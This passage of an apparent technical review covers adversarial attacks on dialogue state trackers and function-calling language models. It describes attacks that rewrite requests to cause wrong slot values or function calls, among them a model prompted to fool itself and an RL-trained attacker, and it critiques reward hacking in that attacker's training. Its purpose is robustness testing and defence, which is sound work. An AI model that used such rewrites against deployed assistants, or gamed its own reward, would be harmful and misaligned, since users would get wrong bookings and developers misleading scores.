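The 240 requests from real speakers are a harder test because LAUG did not generate them. BERT's F1 on these rose from 65.2 to 69.1. This gain is nearly as large as the one on LAUG's own test sets, but it closes only about a seventh of the gap to BERT's score on the original test set, compared with about two thirds for LAUG's sets. Liu and colleagues also sorted BERT's errors by cause and found that those involving unfamiliar wording, the most common cause, fell only from 21 to 20. Retraining on LAUG is worthwhile for a voice system, but the developer still needs recordings of real customers.

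### Why did PromptAttack's data help less?

CoCo and LAUG tested their models on data from the same generator that wrote the training data. This probably inflates both results, because a model can do better on the test just by learning the generator's patterns, such as phrases it often uses. But it can't explain the contrast with TripPy, because the retrained TripPy was also tested on utterances from its own training generator and was no harder to fool.

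A better explanation is that CoCo adds names and slot combinations that MultiWOZ lacks. PromptAttack keeps the values and changes the words around them, so training on its examples wouldn't help a tracker that is bad at unfamiliar names. Adding names doesn't protect against changes to other words, however. PromptAttack and LAUG's disfluency fooled TripPy trained with CoCo data at least as often as they fooled ordinary TripPy.

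The kind of change also matters, because some changes follow a rule that a model can learn. For example, a few thousand examples are enough to show that the correct value is the one after "sorry, I mean". BERT gained 6.7 points on disfluency and 7.5 on speech recognition errors, but only 0.9 on paraphrases, perhaps because no single rule covers every way of rewording a sentence. PromptAttack's substitutions also follow no single rule, so learning to ignore "support" in "give me the support of the adc theatre" helps little when the next sentence has a different odd word.

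PromptAttack's heavy edits received middling ratings for preserving the meaning, so some may also be impossible for a tracker to label correctly. Training can't teach a tracker to recover a request that is no longer in the sentence, so the attack's success rate can't fall below the share of such utterances unless the tracker guesses correctly. CoCo has an advantage here because it writes a new label to match each new utterance. Li and colleagues had three raters check 100 turns, and the label was correct for 96% of CoCo's utterances with rare slot combinations but only 85% of MultiWOZ's own utterances. PromptAttack copies the MultiWOZ labels, including the incorrect ones.

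TripPy's 6.0-point gain on the original test set needs a separate explanation, and longer training might be it. Ten passes through a larger training set update the model more times, even if the added sentences nearly copy the old ones. Cho and colleagues found that TripPy's joint goal accuracy kept rising with more training while its robustness mostly stalled, which is close to what happened here.

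A developer could separate these explanations by training four trackers with the same number of updates:

- one on the original conversations alone;
- one with BERT-M's random substitutions added;
- one with PromptAttack's utterances added;
- one with only those PromptAttack utterances that annotators accept.

If the first tracker also reached about 67%, the accuracy gain would not be due to the attack. If only the last tracker became harder to fool, the broken requests would be the reason the others did not. The tester should compare the trackers by valid attack success rate, so that guessing does not improve a tracker's score.

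### Training without generating examples

Generating altered utterances for a large training set takes time, and Dong and colleagues point to the training method in PAT, the attack on text classifiers, as a possible shortcut. In PAT, BERT turns the misleading prompt and the blanked-out sentence into a vector before it fills any blanks. Yang and colleagues use this vector in place of a finished adversarial example and train the model to make it nearly match the original sentence's vector.

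For a sentence $x$, let $x_p$ be the version with blanks and "It is a bad movie" in front, and let $f$ be the model's sentence vector. The extra loss is the average squared distance between the two vectors over the training set $\mathcal{X}$:

$$L_p = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \lVert f(x_p) - f(x) \rVert_2^2$$

The full training loss combines this with the ordinary classification loss $L_o$:

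$$L = \alpha L_o + (1-\alpha) L_p$$

The classification loss is necessary because a model could otherwise make $L_p$ zero by giving every sentence the same vector. Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 for short film reviews and sentence pairs and to 0.2 for long reviews. They compared the method with ordinary adversarial training on BERT classifiers:

| Dataset and training | Accuracy, original texts | TextFooler, success rate | PAT, success rate |
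|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews, no defense | 89.6% | 48.4% | 43.0% |
| Short reviews, adversarial examples | 88.0% | 40.2% | 43.8% |
| Short reviews, PAT's loss | 89.5% | 30.6% | 36.9% |
| Long reviews, no defense | 93.7% | 82.6% | 30.3% |
| Long reviews, adversarial examples | 91.0% | 39.0% | 28.1% |
| Long reviews, PAT's loss | 92.2% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Sentence pairs, no defense | 86.8% | 69.9% | 66.3% |
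| Sentence pairs, adversarial examples | 82.5% | 53.0% | 73.5% |
| Sentence pairs, PAT's loss | 84.8% | 41.4% | 47.3% |

The TextFooler results are more convincing because TextFooler differs from the attack the training was based on and searches for new substitutions against each model it attacks. PAT's loss lowered TextFooler's success rate on all three datasets.

The comparison with adversarial examples is less fair. Generating them was slow, so Yang and colleagues made them for only a quarter of the training data, whereas PAT's loss covered all of it. Each test also used only 200 texts, so some percentage differences represent few texts. On short reviews, for example, the fall in PAT's own success rate from 43.0% to 36.9% is about 11 reviews.

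PAT's loss could also train a classifier to disregard a sentence like "It is a bad movie" when it begins a real review, and so miss the writer's opinion. In a version adapted to trackers, the prompt would contain a rival slot value, and the tracker might learn to disregard the first of two values even when the user meant it.

### Matching losses instead of vectors

Training a tracker to treat two versions of a sentence alike also fails when the correct answer changes between them. Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, tested this on SimpleTOD. They added training conversations with scrambled names, so that "cambridge" became "bmcedrgia", and changed the labels to match. A tracker that gave the same output for both versions would get one of them wrong.

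Their method, DAIR, compares how wrong the model is on each version and leaves the outputs free to differ. If $\ell$ is the loss on the original conversation and $\tilde\ell$ the loss on the altered one, DAIR minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}\tilde\ell + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\ell} - \sqrt{\tilde\ell}\right)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the two losses should match. Suppose they are 0.04 and 0.64. The square roots are 0.2 and 0.8, so the matching term is 0.36. Early in training, when the model is bad at everything, the losses might be 4.00 and 4.60. The difference is the same, but the matching term is only about 0.02. The model can therefore first learn the task and then learn to do it equally well on both versions.

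Huang and colleagues tested SimpleTOD on the MultiWOZ 2.2 test set and on a copy with unfamiliar names of places in the United States:

| Training | Original test set | New names | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 54.8% | 48.4% | 6.4 |
| Scrambled names added | 59.2% | 53.1% | 6.0 |
| Scrambled names added, outputs pulled together | 51.2% | 40.5% | 10.7 |
| Scrambled names added, losses matched (DAIR) | 60.0% | 56.1% | 3.9 |

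Simply adding the altered conversations to the training data raised accuracy by over four points on both test sets but left the gap between them almost as wide. PromptAttack's defense showed the same pattern with a different tracker and a different kind of change. DAIR narrowed the gap without lowering accuracy. The new names were ordinary place names rather than scrambled letters, so the tracker had learned to handle more than the changes produced by its training generator.

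DAIR's loss matching would be easy to try with PromptAttack, since each altered utterance comes with its original. Utterances that no longer make the request clear would need to be filtered out first. Otherwise, DAIR would train the tracker to do as well on an unclear request as on a clear one, which it could do only by guessing or by getting worse on the clear one.

### Training on other tasks first

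Cho and colleagues trained PrefineDST without using altered conversations. They first trained the language model BART on eight non-dialogue tasks that require skills a tracker needs: recognizing paraphrases, copying exact words from a text, and working out what an expression such as "the same day" refers to. Each task came with instructions in plain language. They then trained the model on MultiWOZ in the usual way.

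The table compares PrefineDST with BART-DST, which skipped the first stage, and MUPPET-DST, whose first stage used more than 40 tasks. The last three columns show the share of initially correct turns that each tracker later got wrong, calculated from its consistent joint goal accuracy.

| Tracker | Joint goal accuracy | Lost on paraphrases | Lost on disfluency | Lost on scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
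| BART-DST | 52.5% | 18% | 30% | 81% |
| MUPPET-DST | 54.9% | 17% | 29% | 86% |
| PrefineDST | 55.7% | 17% | 25% | 80% |

PrefineDST was more accurate than BART-DST and lost fewer turns to disfluency. It was hardly more stable on paraphrases and scrambled names, so most of the rise in its consistent scores there came from higher accuracy. Cho and colleagues had included copying tasks partly to help with unfamiliar names, but they concluded that this did not work.

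PrefineDST's gains are modest but easier to trust than those from CoCo or LAUG. It never saw a paraphrase or disfluency from the test generator during training, so it could not have learned the generator's patterns. Its results also suggest that training on eight relevant tasks can help more than training on 40 assorted ones. This comparison is mainly of historical interest to developers today, since current language models have already trained on far more tasks than either tracker.

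### Retraining for misheard speech

Recent work on retraining trackers has concentrated on speech. Gulzar and colleagues note that labeled spoken conversations are scarce because collecting them is expensive and raises privacy concerns. Researchers therefore use language models to make spoken-style data from written conversations. Speak & Spell, which Lee and colleagues published in December 2025, imitates speech recognition errors. *Keyword-Aware ASR Error Augmentation for Robust Dialogue State Tracking* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2024) reports results from an earlier version of the work.

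They trained a tracker based on the language model T5 on MultiWOZ plus altered copies and tested it on transcripts of spoken MultiWOZ conversations. The test errors therefore came from speech recognizers and not from the method that produced the training data. These are averages over three training runs, tested with the less accurate of two recognizers:

| Added training data | Joint goal accuracy | Accuracy on named entities |
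|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 45.8% |
| Synthesized speech, then transcribed | 29.9% | 46.3% |
| Back-translation | 31.7% | 49.2% |
| Speak & Spell, errors anywhere | 31.3% | 50.7% |
| Speak & Spell, with added errors in slot values | 32.4% | 51.1% |

Retraining on examples made by synthesizing speech and transcribing it gave almost no benefit, although these examples contain real recognition errors. Most named entities were unchanged, so the examples had few errors in the words that matter most. Training can benefit from more errors than customers would encounter, so good training data can differ from good test data.

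Back-translation doesn't imitate speech, but it raised joint goal accuracy by 1.8 points, compared with 2.5 for Speak & Spell. A developer could reasonably try back-translation first because it is simpler. Speak & Spell has a clearer advantage on names, and it also did better when users reworded their requests in natural speech (31.0% against 29.9% for back-translation).

With background noise in the recordings, the added errors in slot values reduced the number of wrong values from 5,907 to 5,726 and of missed values from 3,518 to 3,389. But they increased the number of values recorded for slots the user never mentioned from 1,899 to 2,000. A tracker that has learned to find a station name in "lorri" may start finding station names where there are none. For a booking service, an invented value can be worse than a missing one, because the system can ask the user about an empty slot.

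A better recognizer helped more than any of this retraining. It added 5 points of joint goal accuracy without retraining, twice the gain from retraining on Speak & Spell's data. Retraining still added 1.7 points with the better recognizer, so a developer who can do both should improve the recognizer first and then retrain the tracker.

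## Testing language models that fill slots by calling functions

By turn 4 of the Curry Garden booking, a dialogue state tracker should have recorded seven restaurant slots:

| Slot | Value |
|---|---|
| food | indian |
| area | don't care |
| price range | expensive |
| name | curry garden |
| people | 6 |
| day | saturday |
| time | 17:30 |

Many newer assistants have no separate tracker. A language model reads the conversation and writes a function call, which names an operation and fills in its parameters for software to run. With an invented booking function, the call might be:

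```
book_restaurant(name="Curry Garden", people=6, day="Saturday", time="17:30")
```

*Large Language Models as Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracker through Function Calling* (2024) treats each domain, such as restaurants, as a function and the domain's slots as the function's arguments. The model first picks a function, then receives that function's specification and fills in the arguments.

The call leaves out the food, area and price range because the booking no longer needs them. A wrong price range would have affected the search one turn earlier, which led to Curry Garden. A tester therefore has to score every call in the conversation, not just the last one.

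The older invariance and directional tests can also be used on models that call functions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes an invariance test, in which an agent counts as robust to wording if "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" have the same effect. A directional test could change Saturday to Sunday and check that only the day argument changes. Speech tests can be used too. *BFCL Audio* adds noise, accents and stumbles to about 6,200 spoken function-calling tasks, and noise lowered even the best system's score by about 10%.

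### Score the call, not a summary of it

A language model can represent a user's constraint internally and still leave it out of the function call. A tester who only asks the model to write out the belief state and scores that, as with a tracker, could miss the omission. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight models that search a database directly from the conversation. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model omitted 687 constraints from its searches. In 197 of these cases, measurements inside the model indicated that the slot was active and that the model did not favor a wrong value.

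Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, found a similar gap with standing instructions, such as "For the rest of this search, recommend only Spanish restaurants". When the seven recent models they tested broke such an instruction, they could still restate it 88.6% of the time.

Models also make errors when users change their minds. Dokme and Heck built pairs of conversations that mention the same two values and differ only in a final cue about which one applies. A model passed a pair only if it chose the right value in both conversations. The pass rate ranged from 2.7% for the Qwen model to 72.1% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. This design is worth copying because a model that always picks the first value, or always the last, fails every pair.

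### Several correct answers

MultiWOZ gives each slot one expected value, apart from minor spelling variants. A function may accept many. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, ran into this problem when they reworded 200 single-turn requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark. A Llama model wrote the new versions, and one of the researchers checked 50 of them and found no change of meaning. In a separate test, they kept the original requests but gave the models more functions to choose from. These are the results for five of the nine models:

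| Model | Original | Reworded request | More functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5% | 85.0% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 96.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| Granite 3.1-8B | 94.5% | 77.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5% | 76.5% | 87.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |

Rewording requests appears to reduce the nine models' accuracy by 8% to 19% of its original value, but most of this drop comes from how the benchmark scores answers. One request was for the humidity in "Miami,Florida", which the rewording changed to "Miami,FL". The models filled the slot with "Miami, FL", which the benchmark marked wrong because it accepted only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL".

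Mismatched values like this made up 70% to 90% of the errors. Llama 3.1-70B made 7 errors on the original requests and 35 on the reworded ones. If the same share applies to those 35, about 4 to 10 were errors of another kind, close to the 7 errors on the original requests. Some mismatches may be real mistakes, since a wrong city fails the same check as an abbreviated state.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest accepting values that are similar in meaning. That would work for Miami but is risky for bookings, where 13:45 could be accepted in place of 14:45. A safer method is to run both calls on a test database and compare the results. *SAP* (2026), a method for generating training conversations, similarly reruns each rewritten conversation and keeps it only if the outcome matches the original. Two different searches can return the same trains by chance, so a tester should also compare the arguments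 after converting times, dates and place names to a standard form.

Testers also need a rule for scoring missing arguments. In *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026) trained a small model to operate a phone. It scored 76.5% when every argument had to match and 100% when they allowed harmless omissions, such as a setting that the phone fills in by default. However, the second rule is generous, because it lets a model drop any optional argument, including the text of an SMS. For a restaurant booking, a tester should decide slot by slot which omissions are harmless. Omitting the number of people is harmful if the software then fills in a default number.

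### No fixed list of slots

The 30 MultiWOZ slots never change, but a developer can give a language model new functions at any time. Some arguments, such as the subject of an email, can also take any text. Both are problems for older generators that pick wrong or replacement values from a dictionary, as CoCo and the first PromptAttack do. A language model could instead propose alternative values from the function's description, though someone would have to check that they are wrong.

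Testers can also change the list of functions a model chooses from. When Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor added related functions, raising the average number from 2.7 to 5.6, every model did worse, even though the user's words were the same. When asked for Manchester United's ranking, one model called a similar function that fetched the whole league table. These are more clearly model errors than most of the errors on reworded requests.

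### Asking the user

A tracker has to record something even when a request is unclear, but an assistant can ask the user to clarify. For a sentence like "Oh, I am looking for an uh, expensive, cheap restaurant," the best response is probably to ask which price the user meant. An unclear sentence can therefore be a valid test for an assistant if a clarifying question is scored as the correct answer.

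Researchers already write such cases for both training and testing. To make training conversations, *SAP* replaces a detail with a vague reference, such as "report.pdf" with "that file", and changes the correct response from a function call to a request for clarification. The tests in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) include requests that could refer to either of two available steps. An agent passes only if it asks for clarification and takes no other action, and any booking counts as unrequested.

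An assistant that answered every request with a question would never make a wrong booking, so a tester also has to count unnecessary questions. For clear requests, it is useful to report right calls, wrong calls and questions separately, because an attack that makes the assistant ask "Did you say Saturday?" wastes a few seconds of the user's time, while one that makes it book Sunday causes real harm.

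### How newer models handle altered requests

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, tested seven recent models with requests that fixed templates had made indirect, vague, distracting or contradictory. Average success fell from 97.9% on unaltered tasks to 77.3%, but the severity of the change made a large difference:

| Model | Unaltered | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
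| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97.4% | 87.0% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 100% | 99.0% | 88.5% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 97.9% | 95.3% | 83.9% | 55.7% |

The light changes, such as minor rephrasing, are closest to a label-preserving test, and they lowered these models' scores by less than 3 points. The heavy changes can add a contradictory constraint or make an amount vague. Each altered request still has one intended call, so a model that asked which constraint mattered would fail. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often people could identify the intended call from the altered requests, so the heavy results don't show how often the models misread a clear request.

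Choosing the wrong function caused 89.9% of the failures on altered requests. The function's name is therefore the first thing to check, whereas with a fixed set of slots a tester might look first for wrong values. GPT-5.4 mini solved 21 of 30 tasks both before and after Zheng and colleagues told it to reason step by step about the arguments.

Changing the name of an object can cause far more failures than changing the sentence around it. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) reworded instructions for simulated household tasks, for example by writing "novel" instead of "book". Success rates fell by between 21% and 52% of their original level in models of up to 24 billion parameters, mainly because of such synonyms. The 7-billion-parameter models could match nearly 80% of the synonyms to the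 right objects when they saw a full list, but often failed to pick up the object during the task. Booking assistants have an advantage because the function's description can list the accepted values, but it would be worth testing whether they reliably convert "B&B" to "guest house".

### A second person in the conversation

*Beyond Single-User Dialogue* tests state tracking more directly. Song and colleagues inserted a companion's remarks into MultiWOZ conversations and asked six language models to track only the first user's requests. Average joint goal accuracy fell by 1.1 to 3.5 points. It fell from 57.8% to 54.3% for GPT-4o and from 62.1% to 58.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

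These scores are averages of separate scores for the five domains. They are not comparable with TripPy's 61.3%, which covers all the domains at once.

In one conversation, the user asked about Warkworth House, and the companion added, "I'm curious about the history of Warkworth House too!" The model failed to record the hotel's name, although both people had said it. In another, the user asked for Mediterranean food and the companion mentioned the center of town. The model recorded that the user did not care about the area, although neither of them had said so.

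Three evaluators checked 100 of the altered conversations and found that the companion's remarks left the slots consistent in 94.5% of them. The other 5.5% could have accounted for the whole drop in accuracy, so Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 conversations without inconsistent slots. Its accuracy still fell by 3.6 points. This is better evidence of real tracking errors than the larger drops on altered function-calling requests, because these conversations were checked for consistency. Nobody searched for remarks that would confuse a particular model, so these figures are not attack success rates.

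### A language model that writes its own attack

A second method called PromptAttack, from October 2023, dispenses with masked words. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM can Fool Itself*, asked a language model to change a text so that the same model would misclassify it. The prompt has three parts:

1. The original text and its correct label.
2. The goal, which is to keep the meaning but get a different label.
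3. One of nine instructions for changing the text, such as adding a typo, replacing up to two words with synonyms or paraphrasing the sentence.

A filter then compares the new text with the original and rejects typos and word edits that change more than 15% of the words. It also rejects any text with too low a BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The original replaces any rejected text, so a rejected edit can't count as a success. The attack success rate covers only answers that were correct before the attack.

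Repeated tries raised the success rate considerably. Against a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, each of nine instructions used alone succeeded between 3.2% and 14.6% of the time on average across six tests. Trying all nine and keeping any that worked raised the figure to 42.5%.

These numbers are outdated and come from classification tasks such as judging film reviews. The method would be easy to adapt, since the prompt could contain a booking request and its correct function call. But the filter would have to be replaced with a slot-by-slot check, because changing "cheap" to "expensive" in a seven-word request stays within the 15% limit yet changes the correct function call.

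### Training a model to find weaknesses

Guo, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weaknesses in Function Call Models via Reinforcement Learning*, go further and train the attacker. Their query model learns to rewrite requests so that a function-calling model errs. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries many rewrites and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earn a reward. One round works like this:

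1. The query model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, receives a request and its correct call and rewrites the request.
2. A larger judge model, Qwen3-32B, answers the rewritten request. If it picks a different function from the correct one, the rewrite fails.
3. The judge then reasons about whether the rewrite keeps the key details and still sounds like a user.
4. The function-calling model answers the rewritten request. The query model earns a reward if the judge accepted the rewrite and this answer is wrong.
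5. The rewrites that caused errors, paired with the original correct calls, become training data for the function-calling model.

The next round attacks the retrained function-calling model. To keep the rewrites varied, Guo and colleagues also train the query model to produce batches of sentences that differ from one another, and they stop training before the query model settles on a few patterns.

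The judge's verdict is

$$r_{\text{judge}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_{y'} = f_{\hat y} \text{ and } \phi_{\text{valid}} \text{ is true} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the query model's reward is

$$r_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_{\text{judge}} = 1 \text{ and } y \neq \hat y \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the correct call, $y'$ the judge's call and $y$ the function-calling model's call. The letter $f$ stands for the name of the function in a call, and $\phi_{\text{valid}}$ is the result of step 3. When the function-calling model trains on the rewrites, its own reward is

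$$R_F = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = \hat y \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For any rewrite that the judge accepts, one model's gain is therefore the other's loss.

The method is black-box because the attacker needs no access to the function-calling model beyond its answers. It requires labeled requests and a great many queries, so it suits a developer better than an outsider.

### Where the judge can go wrong

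The judge's first check compares only the function's name. Guo and colleagues chose this because arguments can have several correct forms, but a rewrite can then change the details of a request and still pass. For example, if the query model changes "arrive in Cambridge by 13:45" to "arrive in Cambridge by 14:45", the judge still picks the train search, so the rewrite passes the first check. Only the judge's reasoning in the second check can catch the new time.

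If the second check misses the change from 13:45 to 14:45, the function-calling model may correctly search for 14:45. That differs from the stored call, so the query model is rewarded even though the function-calling model made no mistake. The rewrite then enters the training data with 13:45 as its label and trains the function-calling model to ignore the time the user gave.

A harmless difference in format could have the same effect, since the formula rewards any $y$ not equal to $\hat y$. Guo and colleagues don't say whether "1:45 pm" would count as equal to "13:45". Developers using this method should have the judge fill in every argument and compare each with the original after standardizing the format.

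### Did the training help?

Guo and colleagues ran two rounds, starting from about 1,700 requests written for real tools and adding 300 requests that need several calls in the second. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally many ordinary rewrites, which a language model produced without trying to cause errors. The table gives overall accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard after two rounds of reinforcement learning:

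| Function-calling model | Before training | Ordinary rewrites | Adversarial rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 39.3% | 42.6% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.8% | 47.3% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 51.0% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6% | 53.0% | 52.9% |

The two smallest models gained 5 to 6 points, while the largest got worse. Ordinary rewrites account for more than half of those gains. The attacker added 1.6 points for the smallest model and 2.6 for the next smallest.

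Guo and colleagues blame the decline partly on reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. Qwen3-8B makes fewer real mistakes, so more of the query model's apparent successes would be bad rewrites that the judge wrongly accepted. They also suggest that a strong function-calling model needs a larger query model and a stricter judge.

Reward hacking doesn't explain the results in the table, though it may well have happened. Qwen3-8B fell just as far after training on ordinary rewrites, which came from a model that had no reward to exploit. A more likely cause is something the two training runs shared, such as the original 1,700 requests or the training procedure. Training Qwen3-8B on the original requests alone would help separate these explanations, but Guo and colleagues report no such run.

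The smallest model also became more likely to call a function when none fitted the request. It correctly made no call in 90.4% of such cases before training and 75.1% afterward. An assistant that makes unnecessary calls is also less likely to ask about an unclear request, so a developer should check this figure as well as the overall score.

All of these scores measure ordinary accuracy. Guo and colleagues report no attack success rate before or after training, so their results don't show whether the retrained models are harder to fool. Higher accuracy isn't enough evidence, because retraining TripPy, an older tracker, on PromptAttack's utterances raised its accuracy but left the attack success rate almost unchanged. Measuring robustness would require training a new query model against each retrained model and having people check the rewrites that caused errors.

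### The missing attack

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published label-preserving attack on a 2026 language model that tracks dialogue state. The closest studies each differ in an important way. Guo and colleagues search for damaging rewrites but don't report a success rate. Zheng and colleagues report success on altered requests but use fixed templates. *PQR* (2026) generates realistic questions that make question-answering agents fail, but it targets bad answers rather than slot errors.

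PromptAttack's 18.2% success rate on TripPy could be too high or too low an estimate for a current language model. Such a model was trained on far more ways of phrasing a request than TripPy was, but it also has to handle changing lists of functions and decide when to ask the user a question.

The missing test would not be hard to run. A language model could write ten rewordings of each booking request that the assistant handles correctly, using the assistant's earlier answers to guide each attempt. A second set of ten would be ordinary paraphrases written without those answers. Annotators would then check every rewording that caused a wrong call. If the guided rewordings produced no more valid errors than the ordinary ones, the developer could drop the attack and test more paraphrases instead.
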